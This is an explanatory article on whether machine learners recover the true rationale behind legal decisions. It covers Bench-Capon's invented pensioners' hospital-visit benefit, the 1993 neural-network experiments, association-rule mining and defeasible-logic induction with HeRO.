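# Whether rule learners recover the true rationale behind legal and moral decisions

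## What recovering a rationale means, and the invented welfare benefit used to test it

Computer programs can learn to predict legal decisions from records of earlier ones. Researchers in AI and law, the field that builds computer models of legal reasoning, have asked for decades whether a program that predicts well has also found the reasons that justify the decisions. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, contrasted law, where a correct answer also needs a justification, with speech recognition, where it does not. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, call what justifies a decision its rationale. A rationale consists of a set of conditions and the way they combine. To test whether a program has found it, researchers write a rule (the ground-truth rule), generate decisions from it, train the program on those decisions and check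 which parts of the rule it found.

Suppose a man of 62 claims a benefit towards the cost of visiting his wife in hospital. The benefit is for pensioners, and pensionable age is 65 for a man and 60 for a woman. He meets every other requirement, but the benefits office refuses him because he is three years too young. A model trained on the office's past decisions also refuses him, but it has learned that pensionable age is 65 for everybody. It has reached the correct decision for the wrong reason, and his case alone can't reveal the error. A woman of 62 with the same record would reveal it, because the office would pay her and the model would refuse her. If the test cases include few women like her, the error will barely lower the model's accuracy, which is the share of test cases on which it gives the same decision as the ground-truth rule.

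### Learning from decided cases

A learner starts from a table of decided cases, one per row. The last column holds the outcome, and each other column holds one recorded fact (a feature), such as the applicant's age. The learner looks for a way to predict the outcomes from the facts, and the experimenter then tests it on cases the learner has not seen.

A symbolic rule learner produces readable if-then rules or a logic program. *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law* (Možina, Žabkar and colleagues, 2006) builds on one such learner, CN2. CN2 searches for a single good rule, such as "if capital is above 3,000, refuse", sets aside the cases with that outcome that the rule covers, and repeats the search until it has accounted for all the cases with that outcome. A lawyer can read the resulting rules one by one and object to any of them.

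A statistical learner produces a fitted numerical function. The usual example is a neural network, which passes the facts of a case through layers of nodes joined by weighted links. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output is close enough to the known outcome. One of the networks in the 1993 experiments had 64 inputs, 12 nodes in a middle layer and one output, and so 780 weights. No single weight stands for a condition. Johnston and Governatori (2003), in *Induction of Defeasible Logic Theories in the Legal Domain*, considered it extremely difficult to generate explanations from such a function, or even to verify that it is correct.

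The two kinds of learner also differ in their hypothesis language, which is the set of rules they can express. CN2 builds its rules by joining simple tests on single facts ("age is below 60") with "and", so it cannot express "at least four of these five" in a single rule. A neural network can represent that condition easily because it adds up weighted inputs.

Inductive logic programming is the branch of symbolic learning that produces logic programs from examples. Johnston and Governatori describe its usual output as a Prolog program without negation. Each clause in Prolog gives a conclusion and the conditions under which it holds. The learner can work bottom-up, starting with individual cases and generalising until a clause covers many of them, or top-down, starting with an empty program and making it more specific until it fits. Governatori and Stranieri (2001) write in *Towards the Application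 of Association Rules for Defeasible Rule Discovery* that the predictive form of the method seeks a theory that explains both positive and negative examples, with the help of background knowledge. Johnston and Governatori found little use of the method in law and suspected that the logic itself was the reason. Legal rules have exceptions that cancel earlier conclusions, which a new fact can never do in a program without negation.

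### What would count as recovery

To recover a rationale, a learned model must at least give the same decision as the ground-truth rule on every possible case. This is a much stricter requirement than high accuracy on a test set. The benefit in these experiments depends on twelve recorded facts, which can combine in roughly 52 billion ways in the most recent version of the data, while a test set holds a few thousand cases. A model can therefore do very well on the test set and still be wrong throughout a range of cases that the test set barely covers.

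One can also ask for the same structure, meaning the same conditions combined in the same way. That is a separate demand, because two rules can look quite different and never disagree. Suppose an applicant must have paid at least four of the last five yearly contributions. With 1 for a paid contribution and 0 for a missing one, a single inequality states the condition:

con1 + con2 + con3 + con4 + con5 ≥ 4

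Možina and colleagues point out that a learner confined to plain if-then rules needs ten rules to express the same condition, one for each pair of contributions: refuse if the first and second are missing, refuse if the first and third are missing, and so on. Five yes-or-no facts allow 32 combinations. In six of these, at most one contribution is missing, so the sum reaches four and none of the ten rules applies. In the other 26, at least two are missing, so the sum falls short and at least one rule applies. The ten rules therefore give the same decisions as the sum in all 32 combinations, but their structure is different, and a reader has to work out that they amount to "four out of five". A learner that found only nine of them would go wrong on just one combination, so the missing rule would be hard to detect from the learner's accuracy.

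A rationale can also mean the reasons a decision-maker would give. Možina and colleagues give an example with three credit applications. Mrs Brown, who is blond and rich but does not pay regularly, gets credit. Miss White, who is blond and pays regularly but is not rich, also gets credit. Mr Grey, who has grey hair, is not rich and does not pay regularly, is refused. The rule "approve anyone with blond hair" fits all three decisions. The manager would instead explain that Mrs Brown is rich and Miss White pays on time, which a learner cannot work out from these three cases alone.

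This last demand is close to the legal notion of *ratio decidendi*, the principle on which a decided case rests. Governatori and Stranieri describe the search for it as finding, from a collection of similar cases, the principles that led to the decisions, and they say that identifying it is one of the most controversial issues in law. Precedents usually include some principles as well as facts, but sometimes too few to justify the conclusion, so the stated reasons can be incomplete. They can also be misleading. Možina and colleagues mention the argument that the rule officials follow in practice may differ from the one in the books or the one an expert would describe. A learner that faithfully recovered the practice would then fail to match the official reasons, but would be more informative as a result.

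The type of learner determines which of these demands an experiment can check. If the learner produces a list of rules, the experimenter can compare its conditions directly with those of the ground-truth rule. A neural network produces no such list, so the experimenter usually has to judge from its decisions on carefully chosen cases whether it treats a condition properly. A decision-maker's reasons are even harder to test for, unless somebody supplies them.

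### The invented benefit

Bench-Capon wanted to know whether neural networks could cope with open texture, the vagueness of legal terms whose boundaries nobody has fixed in advance. He deliberately chose an artificial problem because people who do not understand a real area of law well have nothing against which to judge a network's rationale. With an invented rule, the experimenter knows the true rationale and can produce as many cases as needed, with whatever properties the test calls for. Možina and colleagues likewise argue that nobody can establish what a learner has missed without knowing the relationships in the data beforehand. However, invented cases may not resemble a real caseload.

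His invention was a benefit for pensioners, to help with the expenses of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant qualifies if and only if six conditions all hold:

Eligible ⇔ C1 ∧ C2 ∧ C3 ∧ C4 ∧ C5 ∧ C6

The table follows Steging, Renooij and colleagues (2023), who in *Arguments, rules and cases in law* rank the conditions by how hard they expected each to be for a neural network to find, starting with the easiest.

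| Condition | Formula | Type of function |
|---|---|---|
| C3: is the patient's spouse | Spouse = true | A fact that must be true |
| C4: is not absent from the UK | Absent = false | A fact that must be false |
| C5: has capital of no more than £3,000 | not (Resources ≥ 3000) | A threshold on a number |
| C2: has paid four of the last five contributions | Con1 + … + Con5 ≥ 4 | A count, in any order |
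| C1: is of pensionable age | (female and Age ≥ 60) or (male and Age ≥ 65) | A threshold that depends on another fact |
| C6: lives at a suitable distance from the hospital | (in-patient and Distance < 50) or (out-patient and Distance ≥ 50) | A numerical either-or |

The conditions on marriage, absence and capital each concern one fact, which a learner can examine in isolation. C2 is a count condition, which is met when enough of several facts hold, no matter which ones. Možina and colleagues consider such conditions common in law, and cite how the UK and Sweden, among others, decide whether to treat an unmarried couple as married for benefit purposes.

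In C1, sex matters only for applicants aged 60 to 64, because nobody younger qualifies and everybody older meets the condition. C6 is an either-or condition, in which one fact reverses the effect of another. Living far away disqualifies the visitor of an in-patient but is required of the visitor of an out-patient. Neither distance nor patient type shows much of a pattern when tabulated alone against outcome, because the opposite effects cancel out. Možina and colleagues concede that a condition like this might seem contrived.

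All six conditions somewhat resemble real legislation, though. Možina and colleagues suggest reading them as workable versions of vaguer terms, with C1 standing in for "elderly", C2 for a sufficient contribution record and C6 for expenses attributable to the visit. To someone who sees only the decisions, officials seem to award the benefit at their discretion.

The twelve relevant features are age, sex, the five contributions, marriage to the patient, absence, capital, patient type and distance. Bench-Capon added 52 noise features, which are recorded facts with no effect on the decision, for a total of 64. He included them because feeding a network every fact on file takes the least skill, and he wanted to see whether the irrelevant facts would do any harm.

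The data come in different versions, which affects comparisons of results across the years. The original wording of C6 gives only "a certain distance". Bench-Capon's discussion and the formulas above put the change at 50 miles, and distances in the recent data run from 0 to 100. Možina and colleagues used a threshold of 750, and one of their applicants has a distance of 1,320. A learned threshold of 700 would be nearly right in their data but meaningless in the recent data. C5 has a smaller mismatch, because an applicant with exactly £3,000 passes under its wording but fails under its formula. The 52 noise features are all whole numbers from 0 to 100 in the recent data, but half of them were yes-or-no facts in the version that Možina and colleagues used.

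### Two ways of generating refusals, and a way of testing one condition

If a program drew the twelve facts at random from the recent ranges, fewer than three applicants in a thousand would qualify, and a model that refused everybody would be right more than 99% of the time. The experimenters therefore make half of the cases qualify. For these, the program picks values at random from those that satisfy all six conditions. It divides the refusals equally among the conditions, so in a set of 2,400 cases the program makes 200 applicants fail on age, 200 on contributions, and so on.

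How the program fills in the rest of a refused applicant's record matters. In mixed-failure data, which Steging and colleagues call type A, the program fills in the rest at random. Most refused applicants then fail several conditions, and they report an average of 4.1. In single-failure data, their type B, the program makes sure that the applicant meets the other five conditions, so every refusal has only one ground.

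The recent ranges imply that only about nine of 1,200 refused applicants in mixed-failure data would fail exactly one condition. A man between 60 and 64 who fails only on age, like the applicant at the beginning, would appear in roughly one in twenty such datasets. Single-failure data of the same size would contain about eight such men. Možina and colleagues noticed this effect in their own mixed-failure data, where every man between 60 and 65 who failed on age also failed another condition. A learner could ignore sex and still classify all of those men correctly, and the researchers thought it unfair to blame a learner for doing so.

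With their 2023 paper, Steging, Bench-Capon and colleagues released the code for generating the cases and three ready-made files. Two of the files hold 2,000 benefit cases each, one with mixed failures and one with single failures, and half of the applicants in each file qualify. The third covers a fragment of Dutch tort law, the law on compensation for wrongful damage, and contains all 1,024 possible combinations of its ten yes-or-no features. Users of the code can set the number of cases, the number of noise features and the share of applicants who qualify.

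An ordinary test set drawn in the same way as the training data has the same gaps. A dedicated test set avoids this because every case in it meets all the conditions except possibly one, so the decision depends on that one alone. In 1993, Bench-Capon built such cases by varying age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, for men and for women, while keeping the other five conditions satisfied. He then plotted the network's output, which would jump from 0 to 1 at 60 for women and at 65 for men if the network had learned the age condition. Steging and colleagues generalized the method and compared it to unit testing, where a programmer checks one component against answers known in advance.

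Their Age-Gender set has 40,000 cases, a thousand for each combination of age and sex, and 42.5% of the applicants qualify. The Patient-Distance set is the same size and tests C6, with half of the applicants qualifying. A model that ignored the condition being tested and paid everyone who met the other five would therefore score 42.5% on Age-Gender and 50% on Patient-Distance, however accurate it was on other data. Only someone who already knows the condition can build such a set, which is a major reason for inventing the benefit.

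## Neural networks on the welfare benefit, 1993

When Bench-Capon ran his experiment, neural networks were in fashion in AI and law because they seemed likely to save labour. Earlier systems needed an expert to analyse the legal concept, whereas a network needed only a body of decided cases. Critics objected that a network gives no explanation of its decisions. Defenders replied that one could find the explanation by examining the trained network. Bench-Capon turned the defenders' claims into three questions. Can a network learn to classify cases successfully from past cases alone? Does examining the trained network reveal an acceptable rationale? And can one derive the rules that govern the decisions from the network?

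### The networks and their accuracy

He trained the networks on 2,400 mixed-failure cases, half of them qualifying, and tested them on 2,000 further cases from the same program. Each network had one input for each of the 64 features and one output for the decision, with 1 for entitled and 0 for not entitled. Between the inputs and the output, the first network had one hidden layer of 12 nodes, the second had two (24 and 6 nodes), and the third had three (24, 10 and 3 nodes).

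Training used back-propagation and ended when the output came close enough to the correct answer on a preset number of training cases. Steging and colleagues point out that the 1993 paper omits details such as the learning rate, so nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

All three networks finished training and classified nearly all of the 2,000 test cases correctly. The network with one hidden layer scored 99.25% (15 errors), the one with two scored 98.90% (22 errors) and the one with three scored 98.75% (25 errors). The answer to the first question was therefore yes, and the noise features had done little harm. Bench-Capon thought this performance might be acceptable even in a legal application.

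### What the curves showed

He then plotted each network's output on dedicated test cases, first for age and then for distance. The age curves should have jumped from 0 to 1 at pensionable age.

The output of the networks with one and two hidden layers stayed close to 1 at every age, for both sexes. These networks would have granted the pensioners' benefit to a five-year-old who met the other five conditions. The output of the three-layer network did depend on age and sex, but it rose at far too low an age, and the gap between men and women was fifteen years instead of five.

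The curves for distance were worse. When Bench-Capon varied the distance from the hospital, all three networks produced a flat line close to 1 for both in-patients and out-patients, which means they classified visitors as entitled to the benefit at any distance. Two of the six conditions therefore had almost no effect on decisions that were about 99% accurate.

The three-layer network had the lowest accuracy, yet it was the only one that used age at all. Bench-Capon concluded that the most accurate network need not have the soundest rationale. But the differences in accuracy are small, and he reports only one network of each depth, so their order could be due to chance. The flat curves are much stronger evidence, because no small change in the test set would give them the right shape. He also blurred the sharp thresholds in similar experiments, to make the problem more like a vague legal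 term, and got broadly the same results.

### Why the accuracy stayed high

Bench-Capon explained the result by counting refusals. Suppose that there are 1,200 refused applicants, 200 chosen to fail each of the six conditions, and that each applicant also has an even chance of failing each of the other five. Suppose also that a network applies some conditions correctly and treats the rest as always met.

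A network that applies only the marriage condition correctly refuses the 200 applicants chosen to fail on marriage. It also refuses half of the other 1,000, who also happen not to be married to the patient. That makes 700 correct refusals out of 1,200, or 58.3%.

If it applies two conditions, it refuses the 400 applicants chosen to fail on them. Of the remaining 800, half fail the first condition, and half of those left fail the second:

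400 + 400 + 200 = 1,000 (83.3%)

The same reasoning for three and four conditions gives:

600 + 300 + 150 + 75 = 1,125 (93.75%)

800 + 200 + 100 + 50 + 25 = 1,175 (97.9%)

With four conditions, the network wrongly pays only 25 applicants who should be refused. It correctly pays all 1,200 who qualify, because they meet every condition. Its accuracy is just under 99%, with 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases, even though it does not use age, sex, distance or patient type.

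Bench-Capon stopped at four conditions and gave no general formula, but his count implies one. Let *k* be the number of conditions that the network applies correctly. Half of all cases are refusals, and a share (6 − *k*)/6 of these are applicants chosen to fail on a condition that the network ignores. Such an applicant escapes refusal only by meeting all *k* of the conditions that the network does apply, which has a probability of 1/2^*k*. Multiplying the three numbers gives the share of wrong decisions, and so:

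accuracy = 1 − (6 − *k*) / (12 × 2^*k*)

The table applies the formula to 2,400 mixed-failure cases. The last column gives the corresponding accuracy on single-failure data, which is 1 − (6 − *k*)/12 because an applicant who fails only on an ignored condition is always wrongly accepted. The mistakes for one to four conditions and the overall accuracy for four come from Bench-Capon's count. The other figures are calculated from the two formulas.

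| Conditions applied correctly | Mistakes in 2,400 mixed-failure cases | Accuracy on mixed-failure data | Accuracy on single-failure data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 500 | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 200 | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 75 | 96.9% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 25 | 99.0% | 83.3% |
| 5 | about 6 | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| 6 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The formula predicts that a network applying four conditions will make about 21 mistakes on a test set of 2,000 cases. The three networks made 15, 22 and 25.

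The principle behind the formula isn't specific to this benefit. A model that ignores one condition and applies the others correctly misclassifies only the test cases that fail that condition alone. It still rejects applicants who also fail another condition. If it ignores two conditions, it misclassifies only the cases that fail one or both of them and meet all the rest. Such cases are rare in mixed-failure data, however important the conditions are in law.

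The same scarcity affected training. Only about 25 of the 2,400 training cases would have given a network evidence that age and distance mattered. Training ended once the output was close enough on a preset number of cases, so it could end while the network still got most of those 25 wrong.

The even chance of failing each condition is an assumption. *An Experiment in Discovering Association Rules in the Legal Domain*, by Bench-Capon, Coenen and Leng, supports it by describing the generating program as settling each remaining condition at random. The 1993 paper instead describes generating the remaining values at random, which would give different odds. For example, a random record of five contributions contains at least four payments only 6 times in 32. With the value ranges of the recent data, an applicant chosen to fail on age or distance would meet the other four conditions (on contributions,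 marriage, absence and capital) only about 1.4% of the time. Ignoring both age and distance would then cause five or six mistakes in 2,400 cases rather than 25, for an accuracy of 99.8%. Bench-Capon's even chances therefore understate how well a defective model can score on such data.

### Testing and retraining on single failures

To check his explanation, Bench-Capon tested the same networks on single-failure data. Their scores fell to between 72% and 77%. He took this as support for his analysis, which certainly predicts the direction of the change.

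The size of the fall suggests that the networks had further faults. Bench-Capon does not state what share of these test cases qualified. If half did, as in his other data, a network that applied four conditions perfectly would have scored 83.3%. The actual scores are closer to the 75% that three conditions would give, which would mean the networks wrongly paid about half of the applicants they should have refused. They probably applied some of the other four conditions only roughly, for instance by accepting three contributions when everything else was in order. Mixed-failure data would hide such a fault too, because most applicants with three contributions also fail another condition.

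He next retrained the networks on 2,400 cases, half of which qualified for the benefit and half of which failed only one condition. Two of the networks finished training, but the three-layer network never did, and its performance never rose much above 80%.

| Hidden layers | Trained on mixed failures, tested on mixed | Trained on mixed failures, tested on single | Trained on single failures, tested on mixed | Trained on single failures, tested on single |
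|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99.25% | 72.25% | 99.25% | 97.91% |
| Two | 98.90% | 76.67% | 99.00% | 98.08% |
| Three | 98.75% | 74.33% | did not finish | did not finish |

Retraining made almost no difference to accuracy on the original test data. The one-layer network scored 99.25% both before and after. But the curves changed a great deal. The output now rose steeply at about age 45 for women and 50 for men. The five-year gap between the sexes was correct, but both thresholds were fifteen years too low, which Bench-Capon does not explain.

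The distance curves also had roughly the right shape, as the output fell with distance for in-patients and rose for out-patients. The in-patient curve was almost exact, but the out-patient curve rose too early, so the network treated both groups as eligible at 40 miles. Bench-Capon judged the retrained networks' rationale "much more acceptable, if still imperfect". A modern replication by Steging and colleagues also found that training on single failures improved both conditions.

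Even with single-failure data, 98% accuracy can conceal a large error in a threshold. Here the network grants a pensioners' benefit to women of 45. One case in twelve is an applicant who fails only on age. If these applicants' ages are spread evenly from 0 to the legal threshold, as in the recent data, about 24% of them fall in the fifteen years that the network gets wrong. The mistake then affects about 2% of all test cases, as much as the total error of either retrained network.

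### Reading rules out of a network

Bench-Capon's third question was whether one could extract rules from a network without already knowing them. The raw weights were no help, since they did not indicate, for example, that sex mattered more than some of the noise features.

He therefore inverted the network and trained it with the outcome as the input and the 64 features as the outputs. He expected an output of about 0.5 for any feature with no bearing on the outcome, so he ranked the features by how far their outputs were from 0.5. The table shows the top twelve, followed by the two relevant features that ranked lower.

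| Rank | Feature | Output | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marriage to the patient | 0.995 | 0.495 |
| 2 | Absence from the UK | 0.016 | 0.484 |
| 3 | Contribution 5 | 0.920 | 0.420 |
| 4 | Capital | 0.118 | 0.382 |
| 5 | Contribution 1 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| 6 | Contribution 4 | 0.819 | 0.319 |
| 7 | Contribution 2 | 0.809 | 0.309 |
| 8 | Contribution 3 | 0.797 | 0.297 |
| 9 | Age | 0.779 | 0.279 |
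| 10 | Noise feature 8 | 0.776 | 0.276 |
| 11 | Noise feature 16 | 0.720 | 0.220 |
| 12 | Sex (male = 1) | 0.354 | 0.146 |
| Not in the top twelve | Patient type | 0.409 | 0.091 |
| Not in the top twelve | Distance | 0.560 | 0.060 |

Bench-Capon found the list relatively encouraging. It includes ten of the twelve relevant features, all in the right direction, such as high for marriage and low for absence and capital. The missing two, distance and patient type, could hardly appear because neither shows much of a pattern on its own. Two noise features, which Možina and colleagues later called "registered" and "score", rank above sex. Bench-Capon attributed this to some degree of spurious correlation.

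The numbers have a simpler interpretation, which Bench-Capon does not discuss. An inverted network receives only the outcome, so it must give the same 64 outputs for every qualifying applicant. Under the usual measure of error, the best output for each feature is its average value among those applicants. Every qualifying applicant is married to the patient, which gives an average of 1, and none is absent, which gives 0. Each contribution is present in five of the six valid records, which gives 0.83 if the six are equally common. The five outputs in the table average 0.84.

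If this is right, the ranking describes the qualifying applicants in the data and has little to do with how the original networks reached their decisions. Age ranks ninth, although the output of two of those networks barely changed as the applicant's age varied from childhood to old age. A noise feature whose values were high in both refused and qualifying cases would also appear in the list, despite having no connection with the outcome.

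A list of important features must still be turned into rules. This is easy for marriage and absence, and for capital Bench-Capon could find roughly the right threshold by varying the amount. For conditions that combine several features, he saw no clear way to determine which features to combine or how. Other published techniques for extracting rules from networks also failed to find the connections. He contrasted law with tasks such as character recognition and sonar, where networks had been most successful. In those tasks the inputs are all of one kind and each contributes independently, while in law the effect of one fact often depends on another. He concluded that a network might help to test and refine a hypothesis about the rules but was less useful for forming one.

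Aikenhead (1996), in *The Uses and Abuses of Neural Networks in Law*, objected that an unexpected factor may be significant even if nobody can yet say why. Some legal theorists, notably in the critical legal studies movement, hold that the reasons stated in judgments do not fully explain the results. For them, an unexpected factor in a network could be a discovery about the law, while others would dismiss it as a technical anomaly. Aikenhead also warned that rules drawn from unrepresentative data may be spurious.

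Anyone who took noise features 8 and 16 for hidden reasons behind the invented benefit would be making such a false discovery. With real cases there would be no ground-truth rule to check against, and the ranking alone could not distinguish a hidden reason from an accident of the data.

### Who could tell that the rationale was wrong

Bench-Capon had written all six conditions himself, so he knew that the first networks had ignored two of them. Without that knowledge, he argued, nobody could have told that the four conditions the networks had found "were not in fact the whole story". The curves do not remove this difficulty, because drawing them requires the same knowledge.

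The original networks scored about 99% on data like their training data, and the retrained ones scored about 98% on data like theirs. Someone with only one kind of data therefore could not use accuracy to tell a network that ignored two conditions from one that had roughly found them. Retraining produced a better rationale, but preparing the single-failure cases required knowledge of the conditions. Bench-Capon observed that the work had by then begun to resemble the cycle of generating, testing and refining rules that conventional systems required, and much of the promised saving in labour had gone.

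What a network would learn from real claims depends on which kind of data they resemble. Bench-Capon suggested that people usually apply for a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it. Unsuccessful applicants would then fail on one or two conditions rather than all six, and would tend to miss a threshold narrowly, so real data would be closer to the single-failure set. Real data might even be more informative, since the invented applicants who fail on age include small children, while real ones would mostly be close to pensionable age. Bench-Capon thought that a larger proportion of such borderline cases would make a network more likely to find the right boundary.

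He did not regard the argument as conclusive, because it holds only if claimants understand the conditions well enough not to apply when they have no chance. He found that assumption plausible, but warned against relying on it when judging a network's rationale in an area of law that nobody yet understands.

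## Association rules and defeasible rules mined from the same cases

Bench-Capon had found no reliable way to extract rules from a neural network. In 2000 he returned to the invented benefit with Frans Coenen and Paul Leng, this time using association-rule mining, which produces rules directly. The method comes from retailing, where analysts use it to find patterns such as "shoppers who buy bread and ham also tend to buy mustard". The three wanted to know whether it could also find the rule behind a large body of legal decisions. A government could then check, for example, whether its officials were following the legislation.

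### Support and confidence

An association rule has the form A → B, where A and B are sets of facts with no member in common. Its support is the number or share of cases in which all the facts in A and B occur together. Its confidence is the share of the cases with A that also have B:

confidence(A → B) = support(A and B) / support(A)

If 40 applicants live abroad and the office refused 30 of them, the rule "lives abroad → refused" has a support of 30 cases and a confidence of 75%. The analyst sets a minimum for both numbers. The best-known algorithm, Apriori, counts single facts and discards those with too little support, then does the same with pairs of the remaining facts, then triples, and so on. It can safely discard a rare fact early because no combination that includes the fact can be more common than the fact itself.

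A minimum support threshold excludes rules based on a few coincidental cases, but it also excludes rules that seldom apply, such as many legal exceptions. *Legal Rule Induction* (2025) uses a strict version of this threshold, in which a rule drawn from a set of five to ten precedents counts only if it applies to more than half of them.

### Which conditions surfaced

The researchers generated 1,200 cases, of which 600 qualified and 600 were refused, 100 for each of the six conditions. Their algorithm accepts only yes-or-no facts, so they converted each case into 17 columns. Two columns held the outcome, three the age bands (under 60, 60 to 65, over 65), two sex and five the contributions. Marriage, absence, capital, distance and patient type had one column each. The researchers supplied the thresholds for age, capital and distance and left out the noise features, which made the task much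 easier than the one the 1993 networks faced. They set the minimum confidence at 75% and the minimum support at 0.75%, or nine cases.

Two rules for refusal had a confidence of 100%. One applies to anybody under 60 (91 cases), and the other to anybody who lives far from the hospital and is visiting an in-patient (46 cases). Together they cover most of the age condition and half of the distance condition, both of which the first neural networks had ignored.

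No rule linked refusal to being unmarried to the patient, having too few contributions or having too much capital. The algorithm links only columns with the value 1. An applicant who is not married to the patient has a 0 in the marriage column, and one with too much capital has a 0 in the column for capital below the limit, so neither fact can appear in a rule. The algorithm also could not find the other half of the distance condition, because someone who lives near an out-patient has a 0 in both relevant columns.

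The mined rules should have included absence from the UK as a ground for refusal, since the list of columns includes "Is absent" and a 1 there would mean the person was absent. But the same column appears in the rules for awarding the benefit, so the data probably recorded presence in the UK instead. As a general remedy, Bench-Capon and colleagues proposed giving every yes-or-no fact two columns, one for "yes" and one for "no".

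Bench-Capon and colleagues had also misplaced one age threshold on purpose. Their middle band ran from 60 to 65 inclusive, although a man of exactly 65 qualifies. The algorithm produced a cluster of imperfect rules for refusing men in this band. Some covered 13 men, of whom the office had refused ten (77%). Others added a further fact and covered 12 men, of whom it had refused nine, which only just met both minimums. The three exceptions were men aged exactly 65, and looking them up revealed the true threshold. Bench-Capon and colleagues found it encouraging that a threshold supplied by hand need not be exact. However, a minimum confidence of 80% would have excluded all of these rules and so hidden the mistake.

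The counts also cast doubt on the researchers' description of these data as mixed failures. If refused applicants had an even chance of failing each further condition, well over 300 of them would have been under 60, and about 175 would have lived far from an in-patient. The rules cover only 91 and 46 respectively, close to the numbers the program would have picked to fail in those two ways. The refusals therefore look much more like single failures, which would have made the effect of age easier to see.

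Five rules for awarding the benefit had a confidence of 100%, all for women between 60 and 65. Bench-Capon and colleagues call all five valid, but none states the distance condition correctly. The broadest covers 25 women and mentions neither distance nor patient type. Under this rule, a woman who lived far from an in-patient would receive the benefit. Its confidence is 100% only because the data contain no such woman. A rule for applicants over 65 covered 45 people, including two whom the office had refused because they lived far from an in-patient, so its confidence was only about 95%. A correct rule would have to require one of these two facts (the applicant lives far away, the patient is an in-patient) and the absence of the other, which rules built only from present facts cannot do.

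### Learning from the people who qualified

A simpler tool recovered more of the rationale. Dale and Bench-Capon's *A Data Mining Tool For Producing Characteristic Classifications in the Legal Domain* describes a program that groups cases by outcome and reports any fact whose values cover only part of their usual range. On the benefit data, with all 52 noise features included, it showed that every qualifying applicant was married to the patient, was present in the UK, was at least 60, and had no more than £3,000.

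The program then split the qualifying applicants by one further fact at a time. Among the men, the lowest age was 65. Distances were below 50 for visitors of in-patients and at least 50 for visitors of out-patients. Applicants who had missed any one contribution had always paid the other four. Two rounds of splitting therefore yielded all six conditions, including the count condition and the either-or condition. The program found the thresholds itself.

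It succeeded because everyone who qualifies meets every condition, regardless of which conditions the refused applicants failed. It therefore didn't matter that few applicants failed only one condition, a scarcity that had misled the neural networks. But the method depends on the awards being correct, since one wrongful payment to a 30-year-old would widen the age range and hide the threshold. Dale and Bench-Capon suggested ignoring the most extreme values, which worked on a simpler retirement example with 6% of the outcomes wrong. They found only the conditions an applicant must meet. To show that meeting all six is enough to qualify, the program would have had to split the data many more times.

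### Rules that can override one another

None of these methods has a way to settle a conflict between two rules, although law is full of rules with exceptions. Johnston and Governatori therefore chose to learn theories in defeasible logic, which Donald Nute invented. A rule in this logic supports its conclusion only tentatively, and a stronger rule can override it. They illustrate it with a small theory of criminal law, in which the rules run from weakest to strongest:

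| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r1: ⇒ not guilty | The court presumes innocence |
| r2: evidence ⇒ guilty | Evidence can show guilt |
| r3: no motive ⇝ not guilty | Lack of motive can cast doubt on guilt |
| r4: alibi ⇒ not guilty | An alibi can prove innocence |

If nothing is known about the defendant, only r1 applies and the conclusion is "not guilty". If there is evidence, r2 also applies, and because it is stronger than r1, the conclusion becomes "guilty". If there is also an alibi, r4 applies and the conclusion returns to "not guilty". The ranking of the rules is called the superiority relation.

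The wavy arrow marks r3 as a defeater, a rule that can block a conclusion but cannot establish the opposite one. If there is evidence but no motive and no alibi, r3 blocks the verdict of guilty, r2 still prevents r1 from establishing innocence, and the theory gives no answer. Johnston and Governatori welcome this result because they think that in law no answer is better than a wrong one.

### The smallest theory and the search for it

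Every set of decided cases has a theory that fits it, as long as no two identical cases have different outcomes. One can write a rule for each case and rank the more specific rules higher. Such a theory only records the cases, so Johnston and Governatori look for the theory with the fewest rules. They expect each of its rules to cover more cases and work better on new ones, and the theory to be easier for an expert to check.

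Finding the smallest theory is intractable, however. Johnston and Governatori prove this in *An algorithm for the induction of defeasible logic theories from databases* using the hitting-set problem, which asks for the fewest items that include at least one from every group in a collection. For the groups {p, q}, {q, r} and {r, s}, two items are enough, for example q and r. Each group can be turned into a case with those facts and the outcome "yes", and a fourth case added with no facts and the outcome "no". The smallest theory for these four cases has three rules: "no" by default, "yes" if q, and "yes" if r. A program that always found the smallest theory quickly would therefore also solve every hitting-set problem quickly, which no known method can do.

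Their own program, HeRO, settles for a small theory. It builds one as follows:

1. It starts with no rules.
2. It tries out candidate rules at every position in the ranking. A candidate's gain is the number of cases it newly gets right minus the number it newly gets wrong.
3. It begins with rules that have no conditions and makes them narrower by adding one fact at a time. A narrower rule can never correct more errors than the broader one did. If a rule corrects no more errors than the best gain so far, HeRO therefore skips all its narrower versions.
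4. It adds the candidate with the highest gain and repeats the search, until no candidate has a positive gain.

The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best single step each time without looking ahead. On mixed-failure data the gains would shrink quickly. By Bench-Capon's count, once HeRO had rules for marriage, absence and capital, only 75 errors in 2,400 cases would remain for learning about age, contributions and distance.

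Johnston and Governatori first tested HeRO on small theories they had written, with 1,000 random cases for each and some noise features. One theory had four rules, including an exception and a defeater. HeRO returned five rules that are logically equivalent to it. In another theory, either of two facts was enough for the conclusion, but the two very often occurred together. HeRO still found two separate rules instead of one that required both facts.

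Johnston and Governatori also compared HeRO with DefGen, a program that assembles defeasible rules from association rules, as Governatori and Stranieri had proposed. On 125 Japanese credit applications, DefGen reached 87% accuracy with 46 rules and 84% with 55, taking about half a second. HeRO was slower but more accurate, reaching 90% with 8 rules in 2 seconds and 97% with 16 rules in 20 seconds. Johnston and Governatori attribute the difference partly to exceptions, which are hard to detect when rules must meet a minimum support.

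### The theory HeRO learned on the benefit

For the benefit data, Johnston and Governatori again divided the numerical features into ranges using their knowledge of the conditions. HeRO produced six rules, again listed from weakest to strongest:

| Rule as printed | Corresponding condition |
|---|---|
| Award the benefit | Default |
| Refuse if the distance is short and the patient is an in-patient | Distance, half of it and apparently reversed |
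| Refuse if not married to the patient | Marriage |
| Refuse if absent | Absence |
| Refuse if under 60 | Age, without the higher threshold for men |
| Refuse if capital is above 3,000 | Capital |

The theory was 99.8% accurate, with four cases wrong. With ties broken in favour of refusal, HeRO found an equally accurate theory with three rules. Its rules refuse the benefit by default, award it to a spouse who is present, at least 60 and within the capital limit, and then make an exception for distance.

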